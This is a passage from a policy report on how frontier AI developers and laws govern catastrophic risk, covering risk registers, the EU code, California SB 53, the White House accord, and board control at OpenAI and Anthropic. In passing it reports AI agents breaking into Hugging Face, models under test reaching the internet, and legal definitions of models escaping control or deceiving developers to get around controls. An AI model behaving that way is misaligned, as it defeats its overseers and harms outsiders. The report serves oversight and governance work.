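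The invented entry below continues the example of the hacking model with unfiltered contractor access. Campos and colleagues propose most of its fields, and the rest are additions.

| Field | Entry | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Chief technology officer | Campos and colleagues |
| Harm to outsiders | More than $500 million in damage, with possible deaths if hospitals lose power | Synthesis |
| Current risk | 1.3% a year, above the 1% limit | Campos and colleagues |
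| Key risk indicator | Latest model scores 60% on the hacking benchmark | Campos and colleagues |
| Key control indicator | Third security level reached | Campos and colleagues |
| Access routes | Public product has filters; contractor platform does not | Synthesis |
| Action plan | Install the missing filters within two weeks, with staff and money assigned | Campos and colleagues |
| Incidents | A contractor reached a model outside the assigned work | Synthesis |
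| Last independent check | Public product in March; contractor platform never | Synthesis |

The company would suspend the contractors' access until it had installed the filters. It would not need to rank the danger against a service outage.

A shared risk register mainly addresses the problem of departments managing risk in isolation. It gives the finance department a list of safeguards to fund, auditors a list of controls to test, and any employee a place to report a gap. Specialists would keep their detailed threat models elsewhere, because a full account of how to misuse an AI model would help an attacker.

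Staff could easily end up updating the register every quarter while product teams make decisions without looking at it, a habit Luttenton and colleagues criticise. One remedy is to build the register into the systems that grant access, so that engineers could not open a new access route to users unless its entry named a working filter. People could still enter false information to meet a deadline, so auditors would have to test a sample of the filters.

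**A severity scale based on harm to people** addresses dilution. The company could set separate yearly limits on the chance of events that kill at least 100, 10,000 and a million people. These limits would have to fall quickly as the number of deaths rises. Suppose the company allows a 1-in-10,000 chance of 100 deaths and makes the limit ten times stricter at each step, reaching one in a million for the largest event. The expected deaths would then be one a year from the million-death event, compared with 0.01 from the 100-death event. To keep expected deaths equal, each limit must be 100 times stricter than the one before, which gives one in 100 million for the largest event.

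No AI developer could demonstrate a risk that low. A developer could use the figures to decide where to set capability thresholds and how much evidence to demand, but not to prove that a model was safe. A count of deaths also misses some serious harms, such as a small group using AI to take control of a country. Those harms would need a written description and their own limit.

General risk staff could undermine the scale when they combine registers. Because their job is to make entries comparable, they may convert deaths into a business cost or lower a rating that looks out of line with the others. The design therefore needs a rule that lets them question or raise a specialist's rating but allows only the board's risk committee to lower it, after reading the specialist's reasons. Specialists can be wrong too, so internal auditors and outside experts would still check their methods.

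**Limits that business units cannot trade away** address dilution when the company makes a decision. The company would fund the safeguards needed to meet these limits before considering other spending requests. It could charge product teams for the safeguards, as banks can charge their divisions for capital, but a team could not cancel a safeguard to save money.

Ordinary systems for approving exceptions would not work for limits on catastrophic risk. In documentation for its online services, Microsoft requires a legitimate business justification for any exception to its control frameworks, and riskier exceptions may need approval from a corporate vice president or above. That is sensible for most controls, but a limit on mass casualties is meant to hold regardless of any business justification. A company following the US Navy's example would require any exception to have the consent of a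 technical authority with no responsibility for sales or schedules.

Executives could still change the limit, as Anthropic's revisions show. The board could require that any loosening apply only to models that have not yet started training, so that nobody could rewrite the limit to release a finished model. This would also delay sensible corrections. A limit that proved far too strict might keep a useful model off the market for months, so the board would need an emergency procedure and would have to publish its reasons for using it.

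**A separate route to the board** addresses siloing at the top of the company. In Schuett's two reporting lines, the chief risk officer reports on the level of risk and the chief audit executive reports on how reliable that report is. This approach adds a third line, in which the head of frontier safety sends technical findings to the risk committee without going through the executives in charge of products. The directors then see both views if the chief risk officer disagrees with the specialists.

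More reports do not guarantee better oversight. Schuett warns of "assurance fatigue", in which directors receive overlapping reports from several sources and still miss important gaps. BP's board received regular reports on process safety, but they gave it the wrong impression. Safety specialists, auditors and outside testers such as METR should therefore use the same thresholds and definitions and say plainly where they disagree. At least one director also needs enough technical knowledge to question all three groups.

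The amount of new structure needed depends on the company. At a developer with one main product, the safety framework could become the core of the enterprise risk register, with ordinary business risks added around it. At Google or Microsoft, the AI division's register would feed into a much larger one. The main danger there is that a frontier risk could be overlooked among hundreds of others when staff put all entries on a common scale. Any breach of a catastrophic limit would have to go to the parent company's board unchanged, however small the AI division's share of revenue.

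The incidents of 2026 partly test this design. It would probably have drawn attention to Anthropic's contractor platforms, because someone would have had to name a filter for each access route. It might have helped at OpenAI in May, when a team noticed that models under test were reaching the internet, because the team would have had a place to record the warning and an owner who had to respond. It would have helped less with the tests that Irregular ran for Anthropic, because both companies believed the test systems had no internet access. Staff would have recorded the systems as isolated, and the mistake would have remained until somebody tested the connection.

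## What do laws and company charters require, and who can stop a release?

A developer that voluntarily combined its risk register with separate safety limits could also choose to drop the arrangement. Laws and company charters are harder to change because people outside management have to agree. Laws and charters can specify what a developer must document about catastrophic risk, which controls it needs, and who can stop a release that its executives want.

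| Instrument | Harm it covers | Separate document | Internal governance | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, safety and security chapter | Large-scale risks to health, safety and fundamental rights | Yes, sent to the regulator | Named responsibility for oversight, ownership, support and assurance | Voluntary way to meet a binding law |
| California's Senate Bill 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage | Yes, published | Practices that ensure the company carries out its framework | Binding, with civil penalties |
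| Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities | Cyber, biological and chemical threats, and unintended hacking | No | Internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor and a board committee | Voluntary |
| Charter of a public benefit corporation | Harm to people affected by the company, weighed with shareholders' interests | No | Directors must balance the interests | Binding, with wide discretion |

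### The European code

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) sets out one way to do this. Companies can comply by other means, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), and following the code does not conclusively prove compliance.

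The Act defines risk by the probability and severity of harm, much as Guide 51 does. Harm to outsiders therefore counts in full, regardless of the company's own losses.

A company that signs the code must write a Safety and Security Framework. The framework describes tiers of risk, the safeguards for each tier, and the criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. It also includes the company's estimate of when a model will exceed the highest tier reached so far. The EU's AI Office receives an unredacted copy within five business days of the framework's confirmation, so it could see the kind of forecast that Anthropic partly withheld from the public in November.

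Before putting a model on the market, the company must identify and analyse the model's systemic risks and decide whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment. The company chooses the criteria for acceptable risk but must justify them. The hypothetical developer could set its limit at 0.2% a year instead of 0.05% if it could justify the higher figure.

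The code's governance rules address siloing by requiring companies to assign responsibility for overseeing systemic risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the process is adequate. These roles closely follow the three lines model, with the board or a similar body providing oversight. The rules also resemble the academic proposals, but this is not independent support for them, because Marta Ziosi and Markus Anderljung co-wrote some of that research and were vice-chairs of the groups that drafted the code.

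Companies must reassess their frameworks at least every 12 months after a model goes on the market, and sooner if they have reason to think that the framework has become inadequate or that they are not following it. One such reason is a near miss involving their own models or similar ones. OpenAI's July break-in at Hugging Face could therefore have obliged other signatories to reassess their frameworks, if it suggested that the risks from their own models were unacceptable. Each reassessment must list and explain any breaches of the framework.

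### California's Senate Bill 53

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 on 29 September 2025, a year after he vetoed a stricter bill. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025). Most of its duties apply to "large frontier developers", which are companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with their affiliates, have annual revenue above $500 million. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* puts the number of such companies at about five to eight.

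The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), which reproduces the text, shows that the model must also have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
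- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- escaped the control of its developer or user

The definition excludes harm from information already publicly available in a similar form. It sets the severity far below the 10,000 deaths or $100 billion that Alaga and colleagues use, but sets no maximum probability. Developers define their own thresholds, so a developer that accepts a 1-in-100 yearly chance of such an incident and one that accepts a 1-in-10,000 chance could both comply.

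Each large developer must write, publish, implement and comply with a frontier AI framework. A large developer that recorded catastrophic risk only in its internal risk register would therefore break the law. A developer also breaks the law if it violates its own framework or makes a materially false statement about following it, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

This gives legal force to promises that used to be voluntary, but it does not stop a developer from weakening them. A developer that materially changes its framework has to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It can also put some promises in a separate document. OpenAI explains how it complies with the law in its Frontier Governance Framework, but its main thresholds are in its Preparedness Framework. Whether breaching the Preparedness Framework would violate the law depends on how far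 the Frontier Governance Framework incorporates that document.

The governance duties are brief. A framework must describe the internal practices that ensure the company follows it, how the company reviews its safeguards before a release or extensive internal use, and how it uses outside assessors. It must also describe how the company incorporates national and international standards, which gives developers a reason to consult ISO 31000. The duties do not mention internal auditors, a board committee or the enterprise risk register.

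The law applies the framework to the company's frontier models. Brookings describes it more broadly, as a company-wide safety and risk management plan. A parent company's revenue counts toward whether a developer qualifies as large, but the law does not specify which level of the group should oversee the framework. A company like Google could therefore comply without taking the framework to its parent's board.

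Some of the duties could also fail to cover gaps like those of 2026. A developer must publish a report on its risk assessments when it deploys a new frontier model, but "deploy" excludes giving outsiders access mainly to develop or evaluate the model. Anthropic's contractor platforms seem to fit that exclusion, even though about 50,000 people had access. The rules on internal use might cover the platforms, but the law does not define internal use.

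Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most qualifying incidents involve death, injury or an actual catastrophe. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, and this materially increases catastrophic risk. A break-in that hurt nobody often would not qualify. The European code treats near misses as a reason to act, which is appropriate because the first AI catastrophe could be very large.

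Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face break-in. The plaintiffs accuse the company of violating a California computer fraud law and argue that it cannot use its agents' autonomy as a defense. If they win, developers would have a financial reason to prevent smaller incidents of this kind, but the limit on what owners can lose would still apply to a catastrophe.

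Two other provisions help warnings get past management. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of risks from using their models internally, by default every three months. The law also protects whistleblowers, so an employee in the position of Boeing's factory manager could report concerns outside the company.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, Mondaq reported in April 2026. Its drafters took a narrower view of which harms count. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, written before the bill became law, notes that the harm had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. A 0.2% annual chance of a $5 trillion catastrophe would count as foreseeable, but few people would call the catastrophe probable. Such wording can exclude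 the unlikely disasters that frontier frameworks are meant to prevent.

Illinois' Senate Bill 315 provides for outside audits from 2028. California requires a developer to describe how it uses outside assessors. This is a weaker check because the developer decides what the assessors examine.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and executives of six companies signed a one-page document at the White House. The press used two names for it. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* gives the full title as "White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Trump posted it on his social network, Truth Social, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*.

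The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Amazon and Microsoft, which both have frontier safety frameworks, are not among them. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of the text, in which each company promises four layers of checks:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave, during training and after release. The accord mentions cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical threats and models that hack systems in unintended ways.
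2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these groups and ensures that the company deals with what they find.

These controls address public harm, but their structure comes from ordinary corporate compliance. The closest parallel is financial reporting, where controls protect investors from false accounts. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, executives of listed US companies assess their controls over the accounts, outside auditors report on those controls at larger companies, and a committee of independent directors oversees the auditors.

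The accord has no equivalent of the detailed accounting rules that financial auditors check a company's accounts against, or of the public board that sets auditing standards and inspects audit firms. Under the accord, the outside auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what the controls are intended to do. Suppose the invented developer designs a filter to stop 80% of requests for help with weapons, and the filter does so. The auditor could truthfully report that it works as intended, even if the filter would need to stop 99% to keep the risk acceptable.

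Still, the accord requires more than BP's refinery audits did, since those mostly checked whether the required systems existed. The outside auditor and the board committee would also address the weakest area in SaferAI's governance scores, where most companies did not commit to involving internal audit at all. But the accord does not require a published framework, capability thresholds or a limit on risk, so a company could comply while rating catastrophes by how much the company itself would lose.

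The signatories praised the accord. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called it a start, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang saw no conflict between innovation and safety. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, considers it in many ways a positive step. It raises the possibility that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, could hold companies to their public promises. Duball points out that when Trump listed agencies that could act against misuse of AI, he named the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA but not the FTC. A promise of "robust" controls would also be hard to enforce, because a company could defend almost any controls as robust.

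The accord, which Trump called "morally binding", imposes no penalties and assigns no agency to supervise it. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argues that only strong legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the danger.

The accord does not define auditors' independence, set their qualifications, prescribe tests or require anyone to publish the results, and each company can choose and pay its own auditor. A professional auditor argues in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that the accord needs rules for auditors, partly to protect careful ones from cheaper competitors who do poor work. Without such rules, a developer could hire the least thorough firm. National Law Review argues for leaving the technical details open, since a general duty to have effective, independently tested controls may stay relevant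 longer than rules about how to build a model. Rules on who may audit and what auditors must report would not become outdated in the same way.

The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and acknowledged that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. That looks unlikely at the federal level in the short run, since Trump continues to oppose legislation and House Speaker Mike Johnson described consensus in Congress as elusive.

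### When governments can stop a release

Neither the accord nor California's framework duties require a developer to get permission before releasing a model. The European Commission has stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls. A recall could come too late if a model had already helped someone plan an attack, and it would not retrieve copies users had downloaded.

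The US government has forced models off the market without a catastrophic-risk law. In June 2026, the Trump administration applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, forcing the company to remove them from public access, according to the Center for American Progress. Two months earlier, Anthropic's announcement of Mythos had drawn attention to the model's hacking abilities. In August, the administration reportedly finished a voluntary framework for developers of the most capable models but did not publish it.

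The episode shows that a government can act quickly against a single AI model. It is a much weaker template for risk management, because developers cannot plan around a limit that officials have not announced. A company's own decision-makers therefore remain the main check on most releases.

### What a public benefit corporation may weigh

OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, a type of for-profit company that Delaware law allows and whose directors must consider more than profit. Anthropic's board balances shareholders' financial returns, the welfare of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the company's public purpose, as Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains. That purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term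 Benefit Trust* (2023).

The duty to balance does not fix how much each interest counts. Let w be the weight that directors give to a dollar of harm to outsiders, compared with a dollar of loss to shareholders. In the earlier example, a safeguard costing $2 billion a year saved the owners an expected $0.5 billion and outsiders $4.5 billion. Directors would buy it if:

0.5 + 4.5w > 2

They would therefore buy it whenever w was more than one-third. A company that scores risks only by its own losses sets w at zero, and one that counts everyone equally sets it at one. The directors of a public benefit corporation have wide discretion to choose a value between these. Members of the public cannot sue to enforce the balance, because Delaware law allows such suits only from shareholders with a large enough stake.

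The charter thus gives directors permission to spend shareholders' money on public safety, and some legal protection for doing so. Anthropic warns investors that its purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* An earlier draft of the prospectus went further and mentioned conflict with the company's long-term financial interests, The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reports. But this permission does not help if directors never learn of a danger or give the harm little weight.

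### Who decides at OpenAI

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone designated in his place decides whether a model is safe enough to release. The company's internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the risks and recommends safeguards, but it cannot overrule him. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes two bodies above the chief executive that can overrule him.

The non-profit OpenAI Foundation appoints and can remove every director of the commercial company. Under a memorandum that OpenAI signed with California's attorney general in October 2025, the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can order changes to safety procedures and halt a release, even if the model meets the company's own thresholds. The committee can therefore act when no threshold covers a danger, or when it thinks executives have set a threshold too high.

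OpenAI's 2025 agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware also require that, on safety and security matters, directors set aside shareholders' financial interests and consider only the company's mission of ensuring that advanced AI benefits all of humanity. This is stricter than the usual duty to balance. In the example, directors could not reject the $2 billion safeguard just because it left the owners worse off.

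An executive could still present a commercial argument as one about the mission, for example by saying that revenue from a release would pay for safety research, or that a delay would let a less careful competitor take the lead. Anthropic used similar reasoning when it dropped its pledge to pause. The stricter rule also applies only if someone classifies a decision as a safety matter, so a cut to the security team's budget could reach the board as an ordinary financial question.

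The committee is only partly independent of the business. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the commercial company's board, and the foundation owns 26% of the company, so it gains about a quarter of any value added by a release that it might have to stop. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in non-profit law, thinks the agreements protect the public better than earlier proposals did, but finds it "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". To limit the conflict, the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, who joined that board in September 2026, attends the commercial board's meetings as a non-voting observer.

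The committee is not publicly known to have halted any release. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September, but news reports attributed the decision to its own researchers' concerns. The committee may influence decisions without a formal order, since executives who expect a refusal might hold a model back themselves. Outsiders cannot tell whether this happens, because OpenAI does not have to publish much about how its boards work.

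The committee can also act only on the information it receives. Duball cites a New York Times report that staff worries about the security of OpenAI's models went unheeded months before the Hugging Face break-in. The right to halt a release would not have helped with that incident anyway, because OpenAI never planned to release the model mainly responsible.

OpenAI's earlier board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023, stating that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. He returned four days later, after a revolt by employees and pressure from investors, and most of the directors who had removed him left. The case shows that a board with full legal authority can have its decision reversed if the staff and investors on whom the company depends side with the executive. It does not show how directors would handle a dangerous model, because an independent review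 concluded that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not a dispute about safety.

The 2025 agreements could also change. One critic told Fortune (2026) that if OpenAI's structure makes it hard to sell shares at a good price, he would not be surprised if the company asked the attorneys general to modify the agreements.

### Who decides at Anthropic

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Its prospectus describes five classes of shares, which separate votes from ownership:

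| Class | Holder | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and other ordinary shareholders | One per share, together 49.9% on general matters |
| F | A company controlled by the seven founders | 50.1% on general matters |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Limited matters only |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Google and Amazon | None, except where the law requires them |

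The founders decide by majority how to cast their 50.1%, so any four of them can outvote all the other shareholders on general matters, including the election of three of the seven directors. The founders also own large shareholdings themselves, although they have pledged 80% of their equity to charity.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects the other four directors. It has places for five trustees with backgrounds in areas such as AI safety, national security and public policy. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says the arrangements are meant to insulate them from any financial interest in the company. In April 2026 the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, giving its appointees a majority on the board, according to an Anthropic announcement quoted by the business ethicist Ewan Kingston. The trust is not publicly known to have removed a director.

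The trust cannot dismiss Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, or order him to withhold a model. To stop a release, it would have to persuade the directors it appointed to act, or replace them with others who would. That could take weeks, but a model can be released in a day.

It is also unclear whether a disputed release would reach the board. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen an explicit rule sending such decisions to the directors. Under the company's safety policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally make them.

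The board has a safety and risk committee, as the White House accord requires. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that its members are Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official. Narasimhan has useful experience because he runs a company in another industry with dangerous products and strict regulators. But neither man is an AI researcher, so the committee may struggle to challenge the company's technical judgements. Mowshowitz has a similar complaint about the trust, which he regards as a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

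These arrangements protect Anthropic from its investors better than they protect the public from Anthropic's founders. If Amodei wanted to delay a model for six months and shareholders objected, they could not outvote the founders or replace the trust's directors, and the company's public purpose would help to defend the delay in court. If the founders wanted to release a model that the trustees thought too dangerous, the trust could try to act through the board, but Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. Employees might refuse to join in, particularly if they shared the trustees' fears, but most of OpenAI's staff sided with their chief executive in 2023.

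Before the listing, a large enough majority of investors could have ended the trust, according to a paper that Fortune described in June. Several groups must now agree to change the structure. The founders' special share will eventually expire as they leave, and the trust will then have more influence. That may be years away, and Anthropic expects far more powerful models before then.

The trust comes closest to having a veto when a Risk Report relies heavily on comparisons with competitors, because the company's safety policy then requires approval from both the trust and the board. The charter contains the rules on share classes but not this requirement, which the board can change after consulting the trust.
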